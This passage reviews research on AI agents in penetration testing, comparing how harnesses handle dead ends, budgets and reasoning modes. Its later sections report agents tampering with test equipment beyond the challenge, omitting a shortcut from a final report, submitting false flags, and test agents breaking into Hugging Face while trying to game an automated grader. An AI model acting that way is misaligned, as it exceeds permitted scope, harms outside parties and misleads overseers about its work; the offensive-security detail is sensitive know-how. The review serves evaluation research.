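A difficulty estimate might still clearly reduce costs. Codex with GPT-5 spent an average of $0.15 on solved challenges and $0.51 on failed ones. With GPT-5.5, it spent $0.44 and $3.47, about eight times as much on a failure as on a success. Much of that spending was unnecessary, since a cap of $1.50 per challenge would still have left 93 of the 104 solved. But two other coding agents in the study, OpenCode and Pi, gave up sooner on many failed attempts, and over two passes they solved 14 and 16 fewer challenges than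 Codex. PentestGPT v2's median cost of $0.18 per challenge looks low by comparison, but Deng and colleagues do not report solved and failed runs separately, so it isn't possible to tell whether the index made failures cheaper.

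## Limits, critics and the option to stop

PentestGPT v2 makes an agent move on when the difficulty index gets too high. Many harnesses do this without estimating difficulty. Some track the number of attempts or the money spent, and others ask a separate model session whether the agent is stuck.

| Rule | Trigger | Main cost | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt limit | A set number of failures on one path | Almost none | Leaving a slow or unreliable path too soon |
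| Small budget per agent, then a successor | Money or steps spent | Detail lost at each handover | Leaving too soon, though the successor can return |
| Reviewer | A failed task | Extra model calls after failures | Either, if the reviewer misreads the failure |
| Critic | Several agents have failed | Those agents' work, plus extra model calls | Staying too long, because it starts late |
| Dead-end rule | No serious finding after several agents | Those agents' work | Either, depending on what counts as serious |

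### Attempt limits

An attempt limit takes the least compute of these rules because ordinary program code can count attempts, but it is also the crudest. On the invented server, where the folder path took 12 turns, only limits of 12, 13 and 14 turns worked.

That calculation assumed that the agent visits each opening once. A limit is much easier to set if the harness saves the agent's progress and lets it return. Suppose the agent rotates through the login page, the print service and the folder, spending *k* turns on each visit, and the exploit against the print service fails every time. If the agent needs *m* visits to finish the folder path, it has spent 2*mk* turns on the other two openings by then. The folder path takes 12 turns and the budget is 40, so 2*mk* + 12 can be at most 40 and *mk* at most 14. Limits of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 now work, in addition to 12, 13 and 14. A limit of 5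 fails because the agent needs a third visit to the folder and has spent 30 turns elsewhere by the time it finishes.

The example makes very short limits look better than they are, since a real agent has to remind itself where it was each time it returns to a path. But it shows that a limit does less damage when the agent can go back to a path it left.

### AutoPT's state machine

An early harness did not let an agent return to an option it had abandoned. *AutoPT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 20 web vulnerabilities from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable systems. It began with two existing designs. One was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other added a task tree like PentestGPT's.

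In one clear case of fixation, an agent tried a published exploit that had nothing to do with the target, and the server returned "not found". The agent kept changing the exploit's encoding and the order of its parameters instead of trying another exploit. Wu and colleagues comment that even a junior tester moves on after one or two failures.

Yet their own count of failures suggests the opposite problem, giving up early. With ReAct, this was the most common cause of failure for both models, occurring in 65 of GPT-4o's 86 failed runs and 57 of GPT-4o mini's 90. Typically the agent tried a few exploits without effect, declared the attack a failure and ended the run. With the task tree, GPT-4o gave up early in 40 of 96 failed runs and GPT-4o mini in 34 of 97. Wu and colleagues had no category for fixation, so they did not measure how often the behaviour in their example occurred.

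Their remedy, AutoPT, takes both decisions away from the model. It is a state machine, a program with a fixed set of stages and fixed rules for moving between them:

1. A scanner lists the suspected vulnerabilities.
2. Program code picks one, preferring those that are serious and easy to exploit, and removes it from the list.
3. An agent looks up how the vulnerability works.
4. Another agent tries to exploit it, with at most 15 steps.
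5. Program code checks the output for text that would appear only if the attack had worked.

If the text is missing, the harness sends the agent back to step 4. After a set number of failed attempts, it returns to step 2 and picks another vulnerability from the list. The run fails only when the list is empty. An agent therefore can't keep adjusting the wrong exploit forever, and giving up ends only the current attempt.

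AutoPT may switch away from a vulnerability too early, and it can't return because the harness has already removed that vulnerability from the list. If the invented server's print service were on the list and the limit were three attempts, AutoPT would permanently abandon a working exploit about 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues do not report the limit they used.

The AutoPT paper reports that GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 22% with ReAct to 41% with AutoPT, while the cost of all 100 runs fell from $3.49 to $0.99 and the time halved. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's results for individual vulnerabilities average 37% rather than 41%, and another passage gives 36%.

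Those individual results also help explain why a limit did so little harm. Over five runs each, GPT-4o mini exploited eight of the 20 vulnerabilities at least 60% of the time (six of them every time) and the other 12 never. Moving on quickly loses little when an exploit nearly always works or never does. Wu and colleagues set randomness to zero, which probably made the runs more alike.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the attempt limit, because AutoPT also shortened the history that each agent received, gave each stage its own tools and used code to choose the vulnerability. Wu and colleagues did not test a version without the limit.

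### A reviewer and a shared store of clues

An attempt limit treats a malformed command and a hopeless path the same way. MazeRunner, the system that Li and colleagues published in August 2026, has a reviewer session that tries to tell them apart after a failure. A separate strategist session plans, and an executor session runs commands.

The harness keeps two linked records in a database outside any session's conversation. One lists each task, its state and the tasks it depends on. The other lists clues, such as usernames, file paths and error messages, and links each clue to the task that produced it and the tasks that might use it. When the reviewer judges a failure final, program code blocks every task that depended on the failed one. Completed tasks and their clues stay available to the other branches.

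On the invented server, this would let the agent drop the login page and everything it had planned to do after logging in, while keeping the list of files in the shared folder. The links might also help an agent like agent G, which recorded a password but never tried it, because the strategist would see that the password was linked to the login task and hadn't been used.

In a trial run on a practice machine called Interpreter, MazeRunner downloaded a faulty exploit script, then got in using Metasploit, a standard tool that packages known exploits. A strict limit on attempts against that service might have stopped the agent before it tried Metasploit. Li and colleagues left this run out of their formal results, partly because a person did the password cracking at a later step.

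In the formal test, each system attacked each of the ten recent Hack The Box machines once per model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner completed 71 of 149 sub-tasks (48%), compared with 54 (36%) for PentestGPT v2 and 51 (34%) for Claude Code. MazeRunner got at least a normal user's access on six machines, while the others each did so on two. It also took full control of two machines, and the others took full control of none. But seven of its 17 extra sub-tasks over PentestGPT v2 came from a single machine, Kobold. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its lead over PentestGPT v2 shrank to four sub-tasks, 59 to 55.

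The reviewer did not make individual commands less wasteful. Across the ten machines with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues labelled 31% of MazeRunner's commands invalid (repeats and outright failures, for example), compared with 32% of Claude Code's and 33% of PentestGPT v2's. MazeRunner issued about 1,800 commands and PentestGPT v2 about 3,200, so MazeRunner's advantage over PentestGPT v2 was that it issued fewer commands, both valid and invalid. Claude Code issued about 1,700, but it often stopped early.

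The hardest test of a rule for moving on is a machine where nothing works. On Pirate, a Windows network rated hard, MazeRunner with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only two of 21 sub-tasks, both of which the other systems also completed. It issued 459 commands there, more than on any other machine, and 214 of them were invalid. The reviewer can recommend another branch, but it has no evident way to recommend stopping altogether.

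MazeRunner showed a related limit on Garfield, another hard Windows machine. It tried several well-known attacks but never the unusual one that the machine required. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to choose common attacks when it has several options. Switching from a failing task to another helps only if the task store contains the right one.

Li and colleagues did test the store and the reviewer separately, which is rare in this field. They removed one at a time and ran GPT-5.2 on five machines:

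| Version | Sub-tasks completed | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.5% | n/a |
| Without the shared store | 58.8% | About 27% more |
| Without the reviewer | 51.5% | More than 80% more |

By this measure the reviewer saved more tokens than it used. That is plausible, since the executor accounts for 75% to 95% of all tokens and preventing a few useless tasks can save more than the reviewer uses. But the test is biased because Li and colleagues used only machines on which the full system had already gained access. If luck contributed to those successes, almost any second run would have gone worse, with or without a reviewer. The percentages also don't quite match the main results. They correspond to 50, 40 and 35 out of 68 sub-tasks, but the five machines on which GPT-5.2 gained access have 66.

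The test also doesn't show whether the reviewer makes agents leave good paths too early. MazeRunner abandoned viable paths slightly more often than PentestGPT v2 in its failed runs. Li and colleagues also tested MazeRunner without the reviewer, which could have shown whether the reviewer was responsible, but they reported only completion and token use for that version.

### Forty services at once

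A real network has many possible targets, most of them irrelevant. To imitate this, *CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) runs 40 web challenges from hacking competitions together on one virtual machine. The agents are not told what the services are or where the weaknesses lie. The paper's later version renames the system CTFExplorer.

A first agent scans the machine and lists the services. The harness queues them and assigns a team to each, running several teams at a time, so the agents never have to choose between services. The rules set how long each team keeps going.

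A team is up to seven agents that work one after another, each with a budget of $0.30. When an agent finishes, the harness saves the agent's findings and failed approaches. A supervisor session reads this record and writes the next agent's task around the most promising idea. At 50% and 80% of its budget, each agent must review its history, including any unproductive patterns. A separate step then uses the review to decide whether to extend the agent's budget, up to four times, or pass the work on.

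If the first three agents find no flag, a critic session joins. It can interrupt an agent and suggest a different approach. The harness also marks a service as a dead end if a set number of attempts produce no finding of at least medium severity.

The small budgets and the dead-end rule push the agent to leave, while the extensions keep it where it is. The critic mostly changes how the team attacks a service, so it addresses fixation more than it prompts the agent to move on. The self-review has a weakness, because the harness grants extensions for a "strong reflection", which a confidently wrong agent may also write.

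Rani and colleagues describe an attack on a service whose web page accepted a date format from the visitor. The first agent suspected that the server passed this text to its command line. The supervisor put the chance of this at 55%, then raised it to 75% when the second agent got an error that confirmed the suspicion. The next two agents worked out that a filter blocked particular words, and the fifth tried the usual ways around it without success. The critic decided that the team was stuck and listed some techniques it had not tried. The sixth agent used one of them and got the flag. The attempt cost about $4.

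The sixth agent succeeded in this run, so a limit of five would have ended it too soon. The idea that worked came from the critic's notes, while the supervisor had suggested something else. The critic then wrongly judged that the sixth agent had invented its result, even though the harness had already accepted the flag. Rani and colleagues chose this run to illustrate their system, and a single success can't show how often the critic helps.

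### Flags, false flags and extra agents

Across the 40 services, the best models found nine correct flags:

| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Average cost per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | $4.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 2 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 4 | $1.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 3 | $1.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 3 | 14 | $1.23 |

Rani and colleagues divide the services into "solved" and "dead-end" and report that agents spent 2.6 to 4.6 times as many rounds on the dead-end services as on the solved ones. They conclude that most failures come from persisting with wrong ideas.

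The "solved" labels are unreliable and seem to mean only that the team submitted something. GPT-5.2 has 22 "solved" services but only six correct flags. DeepSeek V3 found five correct flags, but its published averages work out only if 37 of the 40 services count as solved. The labels are nearly accurate only for Claude Opus 4.5, which has ten "solved" services and nine correct flags. Each of the 40 services also contained a flag, so none was strictly a dead end.

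Claude Opus 4.5 used 173 agents, 19 on the ten services where it submitted a flag and 154 on the other 30. Of its 133 successors (agents after the first on each service), 124 worked on services that it never solved. GPT-5.2 had a similar pattern, with 60 of its 65 successors on services where it submitted nothing.

Rani and colleagues interpret this as agents responding to uncertainty by adding more agents when they should have rethought their approach. But some of the imbalance is inevitable because a team stops as soon as it has a flag. Suppose every agent, first or last, had the same 10% chance of solving its service. With a limit of seven agents, each unsolved service would use all seven, while solved ones would use 3.6 on average. A fairer measure is the number of services that successor agents rescued, which for Claude Opus 4.5 was at most nine out of 133 attempts.

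They also varied the budgets, running each model with ten agents at $0.15, seven at $0.30 and four at $1.00. Claude Opus 4.5 submitted flags on 10, 10 and 15 services respectively, and GPT-5.2 on 25, 22 and 24. Fewer, longer-lived agents may suit Claude Opus 4.5 better, but it also spent about 20% more with the largest budget than with the others. The difference between 10 and 15 services out of 40 would also arise by chance about one time in four.

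Rani and colleagues changed only these settings. They did not run the system without the self-review, the critic or the dead-end rule, so the results don't show whether any of the three helps.

Their data suggest that the dead-end rule behaves very differently from one model to another. A separate model call extracts findings from the logs and rates their severity, and the rule stops a team that lacks serious ones. Claude Opus 4.5's logs yielded 536 findings, 357 of them rated medium or higher. Every service it failed to solve had findings, about 16 on average, so the rule would seldom stop an Opus team before it hit another limit. Gemini 3 Pro's logs yielded only 17 findings, and only one of the 24 services it failed to solve had any, so the rule would stop a Gemini team almost every time.

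Gemini 3 Pro found as many correct flags as Claude Opus 4.5 at about a seventh of the cost. Model prices explain part of that difference, but Claude Opus 4.5 also persisted longer without finding more flags.

### Tasks with no solution

All these rules assume that a better path exists. A securely configured server or a broken challenge has none, so the agent should stop and report what it tried. *AutoPT* and *CyberExplorer* both allow a run to end this way. In Rani and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 often gave up on its own, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly ran out of money. But every service had a flag, so stopping always counted as a failure and no agent could earn credit for stopping correctly.

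Stopping also doesn't show that a target is secure. Suppose an agent tests 100 services, 80 of which have weaknesses. It breaks into 40 in the first hour and 10 in the second, then finds nothing more. It may be sensible to stop at this point, but a report that the remaining 50 services are secure would be wrong about 30 of them. A useful report would list what the agent tested and what it found along the way. Rani and colleagues argue that failed runs can be valuable for this reason, although nobody confirmed that the findings in their logs were real weaknesses.

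An agent that doesn't stop may claim a success it hasn't had. For example, 14 of Qwen 3's 17 flags were wrong, and Qwen3.7-Max wrote an unsupported report after 85 actions in the *ATOBench* test.

An agent that isn't allowed to give up may also look for a way round the task. Koyalwar saw models go outside the challenge and interact with the test equipment running it, most often on impossible tasks. He suggests that a model that can't find the intended path, and can't give up, will look for another target. In every case, the model concluded that the equipment was part of the challenge before interacting with it. One model had correctly identified the equipment as separate from the target, but reversed its conclusion as its budget ran out.

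Koyalwar doesn't say which tasks were impossible or how many there were. The open models together solved nearly all of his usable websites, so he may be thinking of the broken ones he discarded. Being blocked also can't be the whole explanation. In about a quarter of the runs he checked for unintended side routes, the model used one to get the flag. In one of these, its attack on the intended weakness was already working when it found an exposed credential and used that instead. The model's final report left this out. Koyalwar also says that in two runs nobody had told the models the equipment was off limits, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of this behaviour.

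A much larger incident raises the same question. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

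Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the cybersecurity problems OpenAI gave the agents were impossible. The agents found ways to cheat and tried to get an automated grader to accept the results, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of their research into exploiting the grading system. The article connects impossible tasks with cheating, but it does not attribute the attack to persistence on blocked tasks. Studying the grader is a new approach, which is nearly the opposite of fixation.

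The terms of the investigation make the cause harder to establish. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited METR to the single week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. METR would therefore not have seen it if some agents first turned away from impossible tasks before that week. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the logs. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told the newspaper that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which is a serious weakness in a study of why they acted as they did.

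Koyalwar's explanation would be easy to test on a small scale. Researchers could mix solvable and impossible challenges, and let half the agents submit "no solution found" as a valid final answer while the other half must continue until their budget runs out. If he is right, the agents that can stop should tamper with the test equipment less often. Some of them would also use that answer to abandon a path that works, and the solvable challenges would show how often this happens.

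## Whether reasoning models recognise dead ends better

Attempt limits, reviewers and critics all compensate for poor judgement in the model that chooses the attack. A reasoning model, which produces a long chain of thought before it answers, might need less of this help because it can use that reasoning to work out why earlier attempts failed. Handling dead ends better could mean solving more targets, leaving hopeless paths sooner, or staying longer on paths that work. Most studies report only how many targets an agent solved.

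An agent can solve more targets without getting any better at leaving dead ends. Suppose it spends 30 turns guessing passwords on the invented server's login page, then uses its last ten on the print service. Ten turns are enough for two attempts at the exploit, and if each attempt has a one in three chance of working, the agent gets in 56% of the time. If longer reasoning only makes the agent set up the exploit more carefully, so that each attempt works half the time, it gets in 75% of the time but still wastes 30 turns on a dead end.

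Longer reasoning could also improve some of an agent's decisions about when to move on and worsen others. For example, an agent might leave the login page after five turns, then decide after a single crash that the print service is not vulnerable. Whether it solved more targets would depend on which openings were exploitable.

### Thinking mode on and off

The closest thing to a controlled test is in the 2026 study by Deng and colleagues. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each have a thinking mode that the user can turn on or off, so it was possible to change the amount of reasoning while keeping the model and the harness the same. They ran five systems with each model in both modes, three times over, on the XBOW challenges, the PentestGPT machines and GOAD. These are the percentages of XBOW challenges solved, first with thinking off and then with it on:

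| System | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 45 → 53 | 47 → 54 | 41 → 48 |
| AutoPT | 43 → 50 | 44 → 51 | 38 → 45 |
| PentestAgent | 52 → 61 | 54 → 60 | 46 → 54 |
| VulnBot | 48 → 56 | 50 → 58 | 43 → 51 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 76 → 85 | 81 → 91 | 76 → 79 |

Thinking mode helped in all 15 pairings of system and model, by an average of 7.5 points. The gain was between 6 and 10 points in every pairing except PentestGPT v2 with Gemini 3 Pro, where it was 3. On the PentestGPT machines, every pairing solved at least one more machine out of 13 with thinking mode, and three solved two more. On GOAD, seven pairings took over one more host and eight took over the same number as without it.

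Individual cells in the table are weak evidence, because results varied between trials by 2 to 3 points on XBOW and by about one machine on the PentestGPT set. According to the table's caption, the cells are averages of three trials, but the 85% and 91% for PentestGPT v2 match the best trial in the paper's text, so it is unclear which they are. Still, scores never fell with thinking mode on, so it probably does help these agents solve more.

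This test does not measure how soon agents left dead ends. Measuring that would require the number of turns each agent spent, in each mode, on paths that could not work. The study's statistics on switching and backtracking compare PentestGPT v2 with the original PentestGPT, not the two modes, and its cost figures cover only GPT-5.2 with thinking on.

Most of the improvement from thinking mode on XBOW probably came from something other than helping models to leave dead ends, such as better commands or a better reading of the output. The evidence is indirect and comes from AutoPT, in which the program code, not the model, decides when to move on to another vulnerability. If thinking mode worked mainly by helping models to leave dead ends, AutoPT should have gained much less than systems in which the model makes that decision. It gained 7 points with every model, and the other four systems gained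 between 7.3 and 8 points on average.

This evidence is weaker than it may look, because AutoPT's model still decides how to use the steps within each attempt. A challenge that takes one to three steps also leaves little room to pursue a wrong approach. GOAD would be a better test, but there AutoPT gained a host with one model, while VulnBot and PentestGPT v2 each gained a host with two models. A difference of one host is too small to support a conclusion.

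The harness mattered more than thinking mode. PentestGPT v2 solved at least 76% of the XBOW benchmark without thinking, while the best older system reached 61% with thinking.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

Deng and colleagues also ran the older systems with GPT-4o, a chat model, and GPT-5, which can reason at length before it answers. Moving to GPT-5 helped more than thinking mode did. Scores on XBOW rose by 11.4 points on average, with gains ranging from 6 points for VulnBot to 15 for PentestGPT and PentestAgent. Each of the five systems also took over one more host on GOAD.

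We can't credit reasoning with this gain, because GPT-5 also has newer training data and is better at following instructions and using tools. It may also have seen the XBOW challenges, which have been public since 2024. The comparison between modes avoids these problems because it uses the same model, and it showed a gain about two-thirds as large.

A better model did not help every harness. Cochise, the Active Directory specialist, solved four of the 13 PentestGPT machines with each of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Deng and colleagues argue that harnesses matter less as models improve, because the gap between the best and worst system on XBOW shrank from 12 points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5. However, the four older systems in the thinking-mode test were 11 points apart with GPT-5.2 thinking. As a share of the lowest score, the gap halved with GPT-5 but has not shrunk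 since.

Newer models have also not shown clearly better judgement in the few cases researchers have examined. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-5 choose between two peers, it explored only somewhat more than GPT-4. Claude Opus 5 spent three runs almost entirely on surveying and testing, and never broke into Enigma. In reverse engineering, Nishizaka and colleagues labelled three of ChatGPT-5.2 Pro's five failures as sticking to a bad plan, nearly the same share as for the two weaker agents (at least 21 of 36). Five failures are too few to rule out a real difference.

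### A reasoning model as planner

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, give the most detailed account of how a reasoning model chooses what to attack. They built an agent called Cochise and tested it on GOAD. The agent starts inside the network, past its outer defences, and tries to take over accounts. It has a workstation with the usual security tools and a list of likely usernames. It is told not to try long lists of passwords against live servers, which can lock accounts and alert defenders. It may try a few likely passwords on many accounts and crack hashes on its own machine.

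The planner is OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, and the executor is OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, o1 updates a tree of tasks and findings, then picks the next task and describes it for GPT-4o, which has up to ten turns to carry it out. GPT-4o sends back a summary and the full output. Its history is then wiped, so anything worth keeping has to be in o1's tree.

Each run lasted two hours. Happe and Cito stopped after six runs because two in a row had produced no new accounts or leads. A lead was a concrete weakness that o1 had written into its plan but not followed up before time ran out. Security experts counted the leads by reading the traces.

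| Run | Planning rounds | Accounts taken over | Leads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 61 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 38 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 66 | 1 | 6 |

Each of the six runs took over at least one account, and together they took over five different ones. The two runs with the most planning rounds took over one account each. On average, 6.5 leads were left.

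That number alone doesn't show bad judgement. GOAD's designers filled it with weaknesses, so an agent that surveys it well will find more leads than it can try in two hours, and a better survey would leave more of them untried. The leftover leads look like a mistake because of how the agent used its time. In every run, o1 went down at least one "rabbit hole", which Happe and Cito define as giving the executor the same task for an extended period, for example more than five times in a row. Six rounds, the fewest that would fit that example, are 13% of an average run and about a quarter of the shortest one.

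Happe and Cito name three tasks that tended to cause rabbit holes: recovering a password that Windows had stored in encrypted form, cracking a service account's strong password, and getting something out of a database server. In the first, the agent tried to imitate the Windows function in Python and C# and failed both times. This looks like fixation, since the agent changed the programming language and kept the idea. Cracking a strong password with an ordinary word list is probably a true dead end. The definition of a rabbit hole counts repeated tasks, so it would also include plain loops, and Happe and Cito do not say how many rabbit holes were of each kind.

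They also think each of these tasks could have helped to take over the network, but not at a reasonable price within two hours. They note that human testers report the same habit.

### What the planner could know

The executor may be part of the problem. About 36% of the commands that GPT-4o wrote were invalid, and its main password-cracking tool failed in 94% of uses because of badly formatted hashes. Some security tools also report a wrong username format as a network error. Sometimes o1 told GPT-4o to crack a hash but left the hash out of the instructions. When cracking fails for reasons like these, the failure is almost no evidence about whether the password is weak, so the planner should not rate that path much lower.

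In one run, o1 handled an apparent dead end well. GPT-4o reported that neither of its cracking tools could read a captured hash. o1 recorded the format problem and, rather than dropping the account, had the hash captured again in a format the tools accept. The next attempt recovered the password. A harness that allowed only one failure per task would have abandoned a path that worked. o1 also postponed attempts on locked accounts until later, so at least some of the time it could distinguish temporary obstacles from permanent ones.

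Happe and Cito suggest a circuit breaker that would force o1 to try another lead after a set number of rounds on one path. Since the planner can already reschedule a task, the old path would stay on the list and o1 could return to it.

Reasoning also takes time and money that a count of turns doesn't include. On average, o1 took 56 seconds to update the plan and 33 seconds to pick a task. Over an average run of about 46 rounds, that adds up to roughly 68 of the 120 minutes. The planner also accounted for 94% of the money spent, which averaged $23 per run. Longer reasoning doesn't count against a cap on turns, but under a cap on time or money it has to save more than it uses. A dead end therefore uses up more of a time limit with a slow planner than with a fast one.

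The main experiment didn't test a chat model as planner, so it doesn't show whether o1 was better or worse than GPT-4o at leaving a bad path. Happe and Cito did try GPT-4o for updating the plan early on and found that this prevented multi-step attacks from succeeding, but they give no numbers. This is some evidence that a reasoning model is better at sustaining a long attack, though GPT-4o may have lost details each time it rewrote the plan. It isn't evidence about how either model handles rabbit holes.

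### Ten models in one harness

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on ten practice machines, three times each. All the models used the same harness, which makes them easier to compare. The researchers split each machine's published solution into checkpoints and gave credit for each one reached. An agent could take at most 60 steps, and every five steps the harness prompted it to review its progress and plan ahead.

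| Model | Average steps | Tokens per run (millions) | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 57 | 31.9 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 60 | 43.7 | 22% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 60 | 58.1 | 20% |
| Nova-2 Lite | 55 | 46.4 | 13% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 31 | 16.6 | 12% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 23 | 8.8 | 12% |

The other four models took between 43 and 53 steps and reached between 5% and 21% of checkpoints.

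In the same harness, some models stopped after about 23 steps and others used their whole budget, so the harness alone can't explain the difference, although a model may suit one harness better than another. It is harder to say which models better judged when to stop. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped at about that point. MiniMax-M1 carried on and scored ten points more than Grok, but used five times as many tokens. Nova-2 Lite also carried on and scored one point more than Grok.

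Every machine had a solution, so stopping could save money but was never the right decision. Al-Kaswan and colleagues say that the agents lack perseverance, and they describe agents giving up too soon, repeating the same failing commands, or starting over several times. These descriptions come from reading traces by hand, and the formal part of that work covered 60 traces from three models, so they don't show which of the ten models behaved in which way. Regular prompts to review progress did not stop agents from getting lost.

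The study doesn't separate reasoning models from chat models, and each model ran with its provider's default settings. Its results are evidence that models differ in when they stop, but not that reasoning causes the difference.

### Swapping the model or the harness

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested general coding agents on 120 vulnerable applications whose names they had hidden. They measured progress by milestones, from finding open services to gaining full control. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 got much further than Codex with o4-mini or Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

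The traces suggested one reason. Codex and Gemini Code Assist often failed to recognise unproductive routes and could stay on the same command for a long time. Claude Code monitored its running commands, ended those that had stalled and worked on something else in the meantime. Since o4-mini is a reasoning model, long reasoning was evidently not enough to prevent agents from getting stuck.

A stalled command, however, is easier to recognise than a dead end. The harness can time a command and report that it has run for an hour without output, but deciding that an attack path cannot work requires understanding the target.

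Wang and colleagues then tried to separate the model from the harness. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in another harness, OpenInterpreter, and o4-mini in Claude Code. Neither combination pinpointed an exploitable weakness on any target. They conclude that Claude Code's performance depends on both its model and its harness. The failures could also mean that the models and harnesses were poorly matched, since the agents sometimes stopped to ask a human what to do next and spent steps on irrelevant checks. Testing whether a model recognises dead ends would require combinations that work well enough to reach one.

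The same models can also make opposite mistakes when only the assignment changes. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten websites modelled on real breaches. Wiz sells cloud security, and Irregular tests AI models for security risks. In the tests, run in mid-to-late 2025, each model solved the same nine websites.

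When an agent had one website to attack and its approach failed, it tended to try variations of the same method, where a human tester would change strategy. When it had the whole domain that hosted all the websites, it jumped between them, tested each superficially and rarely followed up promising signs. It solved fewer challenges this way, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The models and weaknesses were the same in both cases, so persisting with a failed method is not a fixed trait of the model. Studies that use only single targets will mostly miss the early switching.

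Wiz Research and Irregular also describe a real investigation in which an agent got stuck. Wiz had noticed suspicious activity from a customer's server, and its staff gave the agent three web directories that an initial scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all directed at those directories, on the assumption that they hid a sophisticated flaw. A human then ran a scan with a much longer word list and within about five minutes found an exposed administration page with a default password.

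The comparison is unfair to the agent. The human had watched it fail, which is strong evidence that the three directories led nowhere, and nobody had given the human those directories as a starting point. But the comparison shows how a prompt can cause fixation. The agent probably took the directories as a hint about where the answer was, much as a person would if a client had suggested them.

### Underthinking

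In January 2025, researchers used the term "underthinking" for when a reasoning model drops a promising line of thought too soon and switches to another, so a long chain of thought may contain the right idea without ever developing it. If this carries over to hacking, longer reasoning could make early switching worse, because the model would have more room after each error message to think of something else to try.

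Underthinking happens inside one answer, where the model gets no new information between thoughts, whereas an agent gets a result from the target after every action. A clear sign of progress may keep the agent on a path it would have dropped if it were only reasoning, but a misleading error could give it another reason to leave.

The closest account of early switching in hacking is Wang and colleagues' description of Claude Code. After finding a vulnerable application, the agent may look for an exploit in one collection, then abruptly search another. It may even download a script, then abandon it to write a new exploit for a different target. Wang and colleagues say this wastes time and makes the agent miss attacks that would have worked. They also praise it for moving on from stalled commands, so its readiness to move on may be useful when a command hangs but harmful when an attack is half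 finished.

They didn't report how often it happened or compare Claude Code with thinking on and off. The other possible examples also lack this comparison. Li and colleagues found that nine of their 12 cases of premature abandonment came from runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they did not vary its reasoning. Koyalwar's agent named the right technique three times and did something else each time, which sounds very much like underthinking, but it was one run. So nobody has yet shown that reasoning causes early switching in hacking tasks.

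Deng and colleagues tested thinking mode in 15 pairings on three sets of targets, giving 45 comparisons. Thinking mode improved the result in 37, left it unchanged in eight and never lowered it. If longer reasoning made agents abandon good paths, it must have helped them more in other ways.

Thinking could raise an agent's success rate while making it less likely to complete the right path once it has found it. Suppose that, without thinking, an agent finds the right path in 50 of 100 runs and completes it in 30. With thinking, it finds the right path in 70 of 100 runs and completes it in 38. The success rate rises from 30% to 38%, but the share of right paths completed falls from 60% to 54%. An experiment that counts only solved targets would show an improvement. Detecting the drop would require checking whether the agent found the right path in every run, including the failed ones.

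Wang and colleagues' system, CheckMate, moves the planning out of the model. A program keeps a list of known facts about the target and works out which actions those facts allow. The model chooses one of those actions, carries it out and reports what it learned. A half-finished attack stays available for as long as its conditions hold, so the model can't lose track of it. CheckMate got an interactive session on the target in 88% of attempts. It improved on Claude Code's success rates by more than 20%, and on 20 targets that both could solve, it took less than half the time and money.

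CheckMate also came with ready-made actions for specialised tools that Claude Code rarely used, so the gain can't all be credited to planning. The program avoids repeating actions it has already carried out. That would prevent loops, but if the rule applies strictly to exploits, the program would try to exploit the invented server's print service only once.

### A 32-step network attack

If reasoning helps with long attacks, the benefit should appear on a target much longer than GOAD. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" that takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was next with an average of 16.

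Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps across its ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each on average. Its failed runs therefore got only slightly further than the average run with Opus 4.6. We can't tell from an average whether the seven runs all stopped at one hard step or at different ones, or whether the agent was repeating itself, surveying without attacking or still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

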